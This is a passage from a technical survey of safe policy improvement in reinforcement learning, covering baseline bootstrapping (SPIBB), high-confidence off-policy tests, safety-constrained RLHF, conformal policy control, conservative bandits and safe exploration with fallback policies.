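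Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, measured this effect on a five-by-five grid. An agent walks from one corner to the opposite corner, and a quarter of its steps go in a direction it did not choose. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions, policies optimised in the fitted model beat the baseline on average, but the worst 1% did far worse than it. More data did not steadily improve the average. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset held only one or two examples of them, and one lucky outcome can make such an action look excellent. When the researchers instead collected data with a policy that chose every action equally often, the same method became safe with 100 recorded trajectories.

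Petrik and colleagues bound the loss of such a policy relative to the optimum by 2γR_max/(1−γ)² times the model's largest error. The error for a state-action pair is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of each next state, so it is at most 2. Even a single pair missing from the records may have an error of 2. In that case, with γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the bound is 1,520, although no policy's return can exceed 20.

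### Comparing policies in every plausible environment

Petrik and colleagues' confidence set contains every environment whose error, relative to the fitted model, is at most

e(s,a) = √( (2/n) · log(|S||A|2^|S| / δ) )

for each pair, where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the records. The true environment is then in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. For 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.07 after 10,000 visits and 0.71 after 100. After 10 visits it is 2.2, so the set allows any response at all.

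Write J(π, M) for the return of policy π in environment M, and Ξ for the confidence set. The policy with the best worst-case gain is

π̂ = arg max over π, min over M in Ξ, of J(π, M) − J(π₀, M)

If the true environment M* is in Ξ, then

J(π̂, M*) − J(π₀, M*) ≥ min over M of [J(π̂, M) − J(π₀, M)] ≥ min over M of [J(π₀, M) − J(π₀, M)] = 0

The first inequality holds because M* is one of the environments in the minimum, and the second because the baseline could have been chosen. The argument does not depend on how the members of Ξ differ, so it also applies if they differ in their rewards.

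A more common test compares the new policy's worst-case return with the baseline's best-case return, even though the two may come from different environments. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a well-understood situation. Both policies then enter a poorly understood one and take the same action, which earns either +10 or −10. The new policy's total is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The common test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, and it would also reject the baseline as a replacement for itself. Taking the minimum of the difference between the two returns avoids this, because the uncertain 10 cancels and the new policy is 1 better in either case. Maximising the worst-case return without any comparison can be even more conservative. On Laroche and colleagues' grid, policies trained this way stayed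 near the centre, where data were most plentiful, and did not head for the goal.

Sometimes the best choice is to randomise. If one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first of two plausible environments and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse, neither action guarantees a gain. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of one half in either environment.

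Subtracting inside the minimum makes the problem much harder to compute. To find the worst case for one policy's return, a program can work backwards through the states and pick the most harmful response to each action separately. It can't do this for the difference between two returns, because a response that hurts the new policy may also hurt the baseline. Which effect is larger depends on how often each policy reaches that state, and that depends on the responses everywhere else. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for one given policy. They translate logical formulas into environments, so that finding the worst one would also show whether a formula can be true, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

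The problem is easy if the designer knows exactly what the baseline's actions do. The baseline's return is then the same for every model in Ξ, so subtracting it does not change which policy is best. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that assumes the fitted model has no error for any action the baseline takes. On a grid problem and a battery-trading problem, this approximation usually improved on the baseline by more than the common test did, especially when data were scarce. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the approximation treats the entire fitted model as exact.

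### Copying the baseline where records are thin

Laroche and colleagues' method, *SPIBB* (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), trades the exact optimum for speed. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability in each state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N times there. Changing the policy changes these values, so SPIBB recomputes them and repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

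Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such step for a state with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline's probability | Enough records? | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but it has too few examples for a reliable estimate, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action 3 gets the combined 0.7 of the two well-recorded actions. The looser variant may lower the probability of a poorly recorded action but not raise it, so it also moves 0.1 from action 1 to action 3. This variant has no safety theorem, although it did better in most of the experiments.

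The proof for SPIBB uses the fact that the baseline is one of the policies it may choose. All these policies make free choices only among well-recorded actions. Between free choices they copy the baseline, and the baseline's own records show where that leads. The fitted model therefore predicts the return of each of these policies to within a known margin. SPIBB's choice does at least as well as the baseline in the model. At worst, the model overrates the choice by the full margin and underrates the baseline by the same amount, so the true loss is at most two margins minus the predicted gain. With M̂ for the fitted model and V_max for the largest possible return, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

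ζ = 4V_max/(1−γ) · √( (2/N) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − J(π̂, M̂) + J(π₀, M̂)

The last two terms are the predicted gain, which nobody knows before seeing the data. Leaving it out and solving for N gives

N = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and returns of at most 1, the first factor is 1,280,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so N is about 33 million. SPIBB needs that many records of a single state-action pair before it may change how often the policy takes that action in that state. A hospital that gave 1,000 patients a dose every hour would need almost four years to collect them, even if every patient was always in the same state and got the same dose.

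In the experiments, N was between about 5 and 20. With N = 20, the formula allows a loss of 128 before subtracting the predicted gain, but the baseline earns only 0.4 on this grid and no policy can earn less than 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these runs. SPIBB still stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, apart from slight losses when N was low and the dataset had only ten trajectories. With N = 20, it was close to the optimum on large datasets.

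Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the baseline was already 90% of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, SPIBB and its variant were the only methods whose worst runs were safe. When the baseline was only 10% of the way there, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and plain optimisation of the fitted model worked better. Another competitor subtracts κ/√n from the reward of each pair to discourage rare actions. On the grid, this worked very well on average at κ = 0.003, but some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. At 0.002 or below it behaved like plain optimisation, and at 0.004 or above the agent ignored the goal.

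### Tighter bounds

Much of the 33 million comes from the term 2^|S|. An action might lead to any of the |S| states, and the proof has to control the estimation error for every possible group of them. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the agent arrived in state 1, if not, whether it arrived in state 2, and so on. Each question has only two outcomes, so its answer is much easier to estimate. There are more questions than states, but their number enters the bound only through a logarithm. The questions are used only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs as before.

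They derive two bounds in this way. One uses the same general inequality as the original proof, and the other uses the exact distribution of errors in estimating a yes-or-no probability. With the settings above, their formulas give these requirements for each state-action pair:

| Number of states | Original bound | Yes-or-no questions | Yes-or-no questions, exact distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
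| 25 | 33 million | 18 million | 13 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million | 22 million |

The number of states now hardly affects the requirement, which is still in the tens of millions because the factor 32V_max²/(ζ²(1−γ)²) barely changes. Wienhöft and colleagues themselves call such numbers infeasible. In their experiments, they started from a small N, computed the loss it nominally allows, and found the smaller N that allows the same loss under the new bounds. With this smaller N, the policy began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data on the five-by-five grid.

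Knowledge of the environment can reduce the data requirement further. Suppose 50 squares of an icy grid have the same chance of a slip. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools their records, so 1,000 visits to each square give 50,000 visits for estimating that chance. Before looking at any data, the paper also removes actions whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst, since no optimal policy takes them. These techniques cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude, but the designer has to know which probabilities are equal. Without such knowledge, users typically choose N by hand, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes.

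### A softer rule and the gap in its proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With N = 20, the policy has to copy the baseline for an action with 19 records but is free to change an action with 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Each action has an error e that shrinks as 1/√n, and in every state the new policy must satisfy

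Σ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε

If one action has an error of 0.1 and another 0.5, moving probability p from the first to the second uses 0.6p of the budget. A budget of 0.06 therefore allows a shift of up to 0.1.

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems. One requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, which they considered too restrictive for their main algorithms. The other instead assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a trajectory, with the average error at the next step less than 1/γ times the current error.

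Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that this assumption fails in very simple cases. In one such case, a state has a single action that leads to either of two end states with equal probability. If the records contain 100 visits to the first state, each end state has about 50, so the errors there are about √2 = 1.41 times as large. This exceeds the limit, which is 1.05 for a discount factor of γ = 0.95. On randomly generated problems with a discount factor above 0.6, they found no case where the assumption held for every state-action pair. The main algorithms therefore had no safety guarantee.

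The repair by Scholl and colleagues restores the requirement that the policy look at least as good as the baseline in every state. To check this, the algorithm now averages the returns that followed each action in the records. Nadjahi and colleagues had used values computed from the fitted model, but the statistical inequality in the proof applies to averages of independent observations. If the recorded returns are independent, the loss is at most εG_max/(1−γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest return a single run can have.

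The repaired algorithm did almost as well as the original on two benchmarks, but its theorem guaranteed nothing at the settings used. The researchers had tuned every method for performance, and for the soft methods they chose δ = 1, which allows the guarantee to fail every time.

They then repeated one benchmark with meaningful settings. A boat on a river gets more reward the closer it drifts to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline's return was 29.5, compared with 20.7 for random paddling and 43.1 for the best policy. Scholl and colleagues allowed a loss of 8, which guarantees a return of at least 21.5, barely above random paddling. With 5,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6, so the policy hardly differed from the baseline. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper error estimate that accounts for the variance of the returns.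 No run fell below the guaranteed level, which suggests that the bound is looser than it needs to be.

With a million steps, a rival method that estimates the variance of each action's value averaged 38.0 in its worst runs, and its lower bound was 37.6. That bound assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between their errors. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of this test because they calculated that it would have needed 1,832,114 visits per pair, though the formula gives about 2.07 million.

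### When nobody has written the baseline down

SPIBB has to know the baseline's probabilities in order to copy them, and no hospital has a formula for what its doctors do. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the probabilities from the records. If doctors gave a certain dose in 30 of 100 visits to a state, the estimate is 0.3. They prove that this increases the permitted loss by

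2R_max/(1−γ) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / 2m )

for m recorded trajectories, and the permitted chance of failure by 2δ′. For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping the extra loss to 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories. The proof also treats the estimated policy as if it had generated the data from which the researchers computed it, and it justifies this step only informally.

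Experimental results differ on how much estimating the baseline matters. Simão and colleagues found little loss compared with knowing the true baseline. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) reports that SPIBB does significantly worse when it has to estimate the baseline.

Sharma and colleagues avoid the estimate by leaving the baseline's decisions to doctors. Their algorithm recommends an action only if the records contain it at least N times in that state and its estimated value is at least the baseline's. Otherwise it returns a "defer" signal and the doctor decides as usual. This produces a short list of proposed changes that a clinician can review. The error bounds depend on N and not on the number of states and actions, but a doctor must be available for every deferred decision.

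They also describe a weakness of methods that lower the estimated value of every rarely visited state. Suppose 100 patients receive a treatment and end up in 100 different conditions, nearly all of them good. Each condition has only one record, so these methods lower the estimated value of every condition and reject the treatment. But 100 outcomes are enough to judge the treatment. Sharma and colleagues' algorithm accepts it, because it requires many records of the action but not of each state that follows.

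### Beyond tables of counts

Counting visits makes sense only if the same states recur. With more than 70 continuous measurements, no two patients are in exactly the same state. Laroche and colleagues adapted SPIBB to a simulated helicopter with continuous position and speed by counting similar states as partial visits and using a neural network to estimate values. Over 300 runs per setting, an ordinary deep learning method trained on the same 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps did worse than the baseline on average. The adapted SPIBB beat the baseline on average with N as low as 1, and in the worst 10% of runs once N reached 8. However, the adapted version has no theorem for continuous states.

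Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recover a form of the max-min argument without counts. Their starting point is an exact formula for the gain over the baseline:

J(π) − J(π₀) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ Q(s,π) − Q(s,a) ]

Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π, Q(s,π) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions π would take, and the expectation is over the states the baseline visits and the actions it takes there. The records contain those states and actions, so only Q is unknown.

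The method trains two neural networks against each other. The *critic* searches for a function f, used in place of Q, that minimizes the estimated gain plus a penalty, weighted by β, for inconsistency with the recorded rewards and transitions. The *actor* searches for the policy with the largest estimated gain. With unlimited data the true Q incurs no penalty, so the critic can always choose it, and the estimated gain is never higher than the true gain. The baseline's estimated gain is zero whatever f is, so the actor's best policy has an estimated gain of at least zero, and therefore a true gain of at least zero. Cheng and colleagues call this *relative pessimism* because the pessimism applies to the difference between the policies, not to the new policy's return.

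This guarantee holds for every β ≥ 0, so a designer can tune β without losing it. When β is zero, the critic may use any function it can represent, like an opponent free to choose any reward, and the actor can do little more than imitate. A larger β allows more improvement but makes the result more sensitive to sampling error. The method did better than earlier ones on a standard set of simulated control tasks. Its theorem requires that the networks can represent both the baseline and the true Q, and that training finds the best actor and critic, but nobody can verify these conditions for a large network.

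*Deep SPI* (2025) deals with agents that learn a neural model of their environment and continue to collect data as they improve. Its bound on the loss multiplies the model's average error on the baseline's data by the average length of an episode and by

1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1−γ)

where D is the largest likelihood ratio between the new policy and the baseline. With γ = 0.95, this factor is 40 if the policies are identical and 107 if D is 1.04, and it grows without limit as D approaches 1/γ, about 1.05. The guarantee therefore covers only updates that change the probability of each action by a few percent, and a larger improvement takes many such updates, with new data for each.

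## Testing a new policy before and during use

SPIBB's guarantee comes from how the algorithm builds its policy, so it covers only policies built that way. A designer can instead use a statistical test, which works for a policy trained by any method. The designer sets aside some of the baseline's records, uses them to estimate how the new policy would perform, and deploys the policy only if the estimate gives strong evidence that it is good enough. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a version in which the user chooses a minimum return and a permitted probability of failure δ. The algorithm outputs either a new policy or "No Solution Found", in which case the user keeps the baseline. The probability that it outputs a policy whose return is below the minimum is at most δ. If the minimum is the baseline's return, this is a high-probability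 guarantee with no admissible loss.

### Estimating a return from another policy's records

The records show what followed the baseline's actions, and *importance weighting* adjusts them to represent the new policy. It multiplies each trajectory's return by the likelihood ratio of the whole trajectory:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/π₀(a_T|s_T)

The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of J(π), provided the baseline has some chance of taking each action the new policy might take. In an example with a single decision, the baseline gives a large dose to 20% of patients and the new policy would give it to 40%. Each large-dose record has weight 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each small-dose record has weight 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If large doses return 0.9 on average and small ones 0.5, the baseline's return is 0.58 and the estimate for the new policy is 0.2 × 2 ×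 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.66. Like SPIBB, the calculation requires the baseline's action probabilities.

An algorithm that tests many candidates on the same records will eventually pass a bad one by luck. If each test has at most a δ chance of passing a bad policy, testing two candidates can raise the chance of a mistake to as much as 2δ. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one fifth of the trajectories to choose a single candidate and test only that candidate on the other four fifths. When data are scarce, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training records but fail the test. To prevent this, the algorithm can restrict the search to blends of the baseline and a new policy, and choose the proportions by cross-validation.

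The test needs a lower confidence bound on the average weighted return, and the paper compares three. The strictest makes no assumption about how the returns are distributed. It caps each weighted return at some level c, which can only lower the estimate. It then subtracts one penalty for the spread of the values and another of 7c·log(2/δ)/(3(m−1)), where m is the number of test trajectories. With c = 100, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second penalty alone is 0.86, on a scale where no unweighted return exceeds 1. The other two bounds are tighter but only approximate. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the data. On simulated data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns, the strict bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, the rate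 it is meant to allow.

### Why long horizons defeat the test

The weight is a product of one factor per decision, so small differences between the policies compound. Suppose that each hour the baseline gives a large dose with probability 0.5 and the new policy does so with probability 0.6. Suppose also that every patient's return is 0.5 whatever the doses, so only the weights vary. Each hour contributes a factor of 1.2 or 0.8, with mean 1 and mean square 1.04. The variance of the weight over T hours is therefore 1.04^T − 1.

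| Hourly decisions | Variance of the weight | Patients needed for a 95% lower bound within 0.05 of the true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 11 |
| 24 | 1.56 | 423 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 13,400 |
| 240 | 12,245 | 3.3 million |

These figures use the normal approximation, and the strict bound needs more data. After 240 hours, a patient who received 120 large and 120 small doses has a weight of 0.0075, although the average weight is 1. A few patients with enormous weights bring the average up to 1, and a sample of a few hundred will often include none of them. The estimate is then far too low, and even a very good policy fails the test.

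Policies that differ more from the baseline fail the test sooner. If the new policy always gives the large dose, a patient's weight after 24 hours is 2²⁴, about 17 million, if all 24 recorded doses were large, and zero otherwise. In a dataset the size of GLUCOSE's, with 5,228 patients, the chance that at least one patient received only large doses is about 1 in 3,200. If none did, the estimated return is zero and the hospital keeps the baseline.

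On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the strict bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It allowed an improvement with 900, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation. With 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. Thomas and colleagues also ran the method repeatedly, collecting new data with each accepted policy. The bootstrap version then found improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. On Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6% of the accepted policies were bad, compared with the 5% allowed, and the method made no errors on a small grid or in an advertising problem built from a company's data. The minimum return in these experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's return, so the comparison with the baseline is only as accurate as that estimate.

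Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. The repeated experiments also reused test records from earlier rounds, which had already influenced the choice of later candidates. The researchers expected the resulting bias to be small compared with how conservative the strict bound is, but the proof does not account for it.

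### Testing a language model for harm

The same design works for any quantity that the user can estimate from data. A *Seldonian algorithm* starts from a measure g of bad behaviour, where g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and guarantees that its output satisfies g ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. The output "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that always returns it meets the definition.

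Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, needs no importance weights because the candidate model can write new replies to the test prompts and a program can score them. The length of a reply therefore does not inflate the variance. Testing a hospital treatment policy in the same way would mean letting it treat patients.

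The scores come from two models trained on human comparisons of replies. A reward model estimates how helpful a reply is, and a cost model estimates how harmful it is. Training looks for the most helpful policy, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, that satisfies

average cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the permitted level of harm, normally 0, and K adds a margin so that the candidate is likely to pass the final test. In that test, the candidate answers 4,000 held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the average is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 5, the bound at δ = 0.1 is −0.3 + 1.28 × 5/√4000, or about −0.2. With τ = 0, the candidate passes because this bound is below τ.

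The theorem concerns scores from the learned cost model, not people's judgments of harm. If the model gives a low cost to some kind of dangerous advice, a policy that gives such advice can pass the test. Training also doesn't determine where zero lies on the cost scale. The cost model learns only from which of two replies people found more harmful, and its predictions depend on the difference between the two costs. Adding 10 to every cost would therefore leave the predictions unchanged but make the candidate above fail. Safe RLHF, the earlier method on which HC-RLHF builds, gave zero a meaning by adding training terms that pushed the costs of harmful replies up and those of harmless replies down. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

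Because the constraint applies to an average, many mildly good replies can offset a few terrible ones. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 replies, and that users' prompts have the same distribution as the test prompts. People who reword their requests to get around the safeguards violate the second assumption. The test compares the new model with the reference policy only if the developer sets τ to the reference policy's average cost.

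In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the constraint on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 straight successes would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. However, every candidate was acceptable and passed, so the trials do not show whether the test would reject a bad one. In another experiment, with one training run at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

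To check the results without the cost model, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to compare replies to 100 unseen prompts. For one of the models, GPT-4o mini judged HC-RLHF's reply more harmless than the reference model's on 85 prompts and less harmless on 7. This suggests a large average improvement, but the judge was another language model, and the theorem sets no limit on cases like those 7, where the reply got less harmless.

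### Capping the new policy instead of rejecting it

A pass-or-fail test wastes a policy that is mostly good but sometimes too risky. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, blend it with the baseline, as far as the baseline's records justify. The user names a loss, such as 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and a tolerated average loss α. For a cap β, the blended policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

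min( π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) )

where x is the situation. When β is very small, the cap applies to every action and the result is the baseline. When β is very large, it applies to none and the result is the new policy. Quantilization also limits the likelihood ratio, but here the data determine the limit.

In a hypothetical example, the baseline gives small, medium and large doses with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the new policy uses 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Half of all large doses cause harm, compared with 2% of the others. With β = 2, the capped values are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.02. These add up to 0.72, so dividing each by 0.72 gives the final probabilities.

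| β | Small | Medium | Large | True risk | Estimate from 100 records | Estimate from 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (baseline) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.059 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.080 | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| 30 (new policy) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.164 | 0.357 | 0.188 |

The method chooses β by trying values in increasing order. For each value, it reweights the baseline's records by the likelihood ratio and computes the average loss, including one imaginary record for the next, unseen action. This record has the greatest possible loss and the largest weight any action could have. The method stops at the first β whose estimate exceeds α and uses the value before it. The last two columns of the table show the estimates for records that match the true frequencies exactly. With α = 0.05, 100 records allow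 only the baseline among the table's four values, while 1,000 records allow β = 2.

Testing many caps on the same data would normally bias the result, just as testing many candidates does. Prinster and colleagues show that the bias is small if the choice of β is stable. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

where ε is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. At α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The proof uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute when the data come from several earlier policies, so the experiments use an approximation.

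During use, the agent can apply the cap by *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β·π₀(a|x)/π(a|x)), and otherwise draws again. With β = 2, it accepts every small or medium dose but only one large dose in fifteen, and needs about 1.4 draws per decision. For a language model, this avoids summing probabilities over every possible reply, but the program must be able to compute a given reply's probability under both policies. If the new policy strongly favours replies that the baseline almost never gives, the agent may need a great many draws.

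The theorem bounds the chosen loss at about α, so it guarantees "no worse than the baseline" only for that loss, and only if α equals the baseline's average loss. The reward, and anything else the loss does not measure, can still get worse. Setting α at the baseline's level also leaves almost no room to improve. The estimate for the baseline includes the imaginary worst-case record, so it will usually exceed α, and the search stops at the baseline. This happens even when the new policy is safer than the baseline, because the search cannot reach a large β after a smaller one has failed. In practice, the user has to tolerate somewhat more harm than the baseline causes.

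The guarantee holds in expectation, whereas a Seldonian guarantee holds with high probability, and the risk for a particular kind of patient may be higher than α. However, the method can make a risky policy usable when a Seldonian test could only reject it.

Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The first tests a method for choosing which claims to keep in a language model's answers to medical questions. This method is related to the cap on policies but does not use it. At 20 target levels from 0.5% to 10%, the share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the methods it was compared with. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the false claims by comparing claims with reference answers, so the result depends on the accuracy of those labels.

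The second experiment does test the cap, using three datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. In each, a model chose which records to learn from. Without the cap, it tended to choose unusual records, which the researchers had made more likely to be forbidden. With the cap, the rate of forbidden choices stayed at the target of 0.2 while prediction error fell, in some cases further than without the cap.

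The third experiment used a small language model to design sequences of 32 symbols, a stand-in for protein design in which some pairs of neighbouring symbols make a sequence invalid. The researchers trained the model for 20 rounds on comparisons between its own designs. Without a cap on the rate of invalid designs, that rate soon exceeded 80%. With a cap, it followed the chosen tolerance, α. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 0.6 permits three invalid designs in five, which is acceptable for a computer search but far from matching a baseline that rarely fails.

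### Saving reward to pay for exploration

A test on old records cannot approve an action that the baseline never takes. An agent can learn about such an action only by trying it, and the trial may go badly. *Conservative bandits*, which Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and Szepesvári introduced in 2016, limit the cost of these trials. In a *bandit* problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average rewards, and its choices do not affect later rounds. One option is the baseline, with average reward μ₀. After every round t, the agent's total expected reward must satisfy

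total after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

Here α is the share of the baseline's reward that the agent may give up. If the baseline's mean reward μ₀ is 0.5 and α = 0.1, the agent must average at least 0.45. Each round with the baseline adds 0.05 to the agent's surplus over that minimum. An untested option might earn nothing, and trying it once could use up 0.45 of the surplus, so the agent plays the baseline nine times before its first trial. If the trial earns nothing, the total after ten rounds is 4.5, exactly the minimum. With α = 0.01, the agent must play the baseline 99 times first.

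The algorithm repeats this calculation in every round. It first picks the option with the highest plausible reward, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. It then calculates a pessimistic total, using the lowest plausible average for each option it has tried and for the one it just picked. If that total meets the minimum, it plays the option it picked, and otherwise it plays the baseline. Once the data show that an option's average reward is above 0.45, playing that option widens the margin between the total and the minimum.

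The waiting loses reward if a better option exists. Suppose one option is better than the baseline by Δ. The agent needs roughly 1/Δ² trials to find out, and savings of roughly 1/Δ to cover its uncertainty during those trials. It saves αμ₀ per baseline round, so it needs about 1/(Δαμ₀) such rounds, each of which loses Δ relative to the better option. The Δ cancels, leaving extra regret of about 1/(αμ₀) per option. In the example, this is 20 per option at α = 0.1 and 200 at α = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wu and colleagues prove that the total extra regret is at most of order K/(αμ₀), up to logarithms, and that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of this order. Ordinary bandit regret grows as √(KT) over T rounds, so the extra regret becomes relatively small in a long run.

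At α = 0, the agent must do no worse than the baseline at any moment. Playing the baseline never puts it above the required minimum, so it can never try an option that might be worse. A positive α permits learning but limits only the running total of reward. After 1,000 rounds with the baseline at α = 0.1, the agent's total is 50 above the required minimum, which is enough for 111 rounds in a row with no reward, or 111 consecutive failed treatments if each round is a different patient.

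### Falling back on a safe policy

Outside bandit problems, a bad action can also lead to a situation where every later action is costly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, deal with this by keeping a cautious baseline ready to take over. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has a budget d for the expected total cost (from collisions, for example) of each episode. Before each new action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the baseline. The agent takes the action if the sum is below d, and otherwise the baseline acts.

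Ignoring discounting, suppose 4 of a budget of 10 is already spent. The agent proposes an action that costs 2, after which the baseline would cost at most 3 more. The total is at most 9, so the action goes ahead. With 6 now spent, the agent proposes another action that could raise the remaining cost to 5, for a total of 11. The baseline takes over instead and can finish within 9. Because the check always includes the cost of falling back to the baseline, the agent does not enter a situation that the baseline cannot handle within the budget.

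SOOPER trains its new policy inside a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends whenever the baseline would have to take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely do better. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations that the model predicts poorly. As the model's predictions improve, the pessimistic cost estimates fall and the baseline takes over less often.

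Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the budget in expectation, including those during learning. They also prove that total regret against the best policy within the budget grows more slowly than the number of episodes, under these conditions:

- random disturbances in the environment follow a normal distribution;
- the environment, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast;
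- the true environment always lies within the learned model's error margins;
- the baseline stays within the budget in every environment that the initial model allows.

The safety theorem limits only the cost, so the agent may get less reward than the baseline in early episodes. The regret theorem still limits the agent's average shortfall against the baseline, because the baseline meets the budget and the best policy within the budget must do at least as well. Setting the budget d to the baseline's expected cost would make the agent no worse than the baseline on cost. But any uncertainty would then push the pessimistic cost estimate over the budget, and the baseline would have to act from the start.

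The experiments use a group of neural networks as the model and the disagreement among them in place of the error margins, so the theorem's conditions may not hold. SOOPER still stayed within its cost limit on all five simulated tasks where the baseline came from an inaccurate simulator. Two standard methods for learning under a cost limit and an earlier safe-exploration method started from the same baselines. Whenever one of them stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned at least as much reward.

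The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to steer around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, it reached about twice the baseline's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout. The car went back to the start after each attempt, and Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn safely in a single run without resets.

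## Asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

SOOPER can explore safely because it starts with a policy that stays within budget in every environment its model allows. Without such a policy, an agent faces the Heaven or Hell problem again: it can learn which of two actions leads to Hell only by taking one, when it is too late to use the answer. Yet most algorithms with regret guarantees learn by trying untested actions. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. Entering traps may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery.

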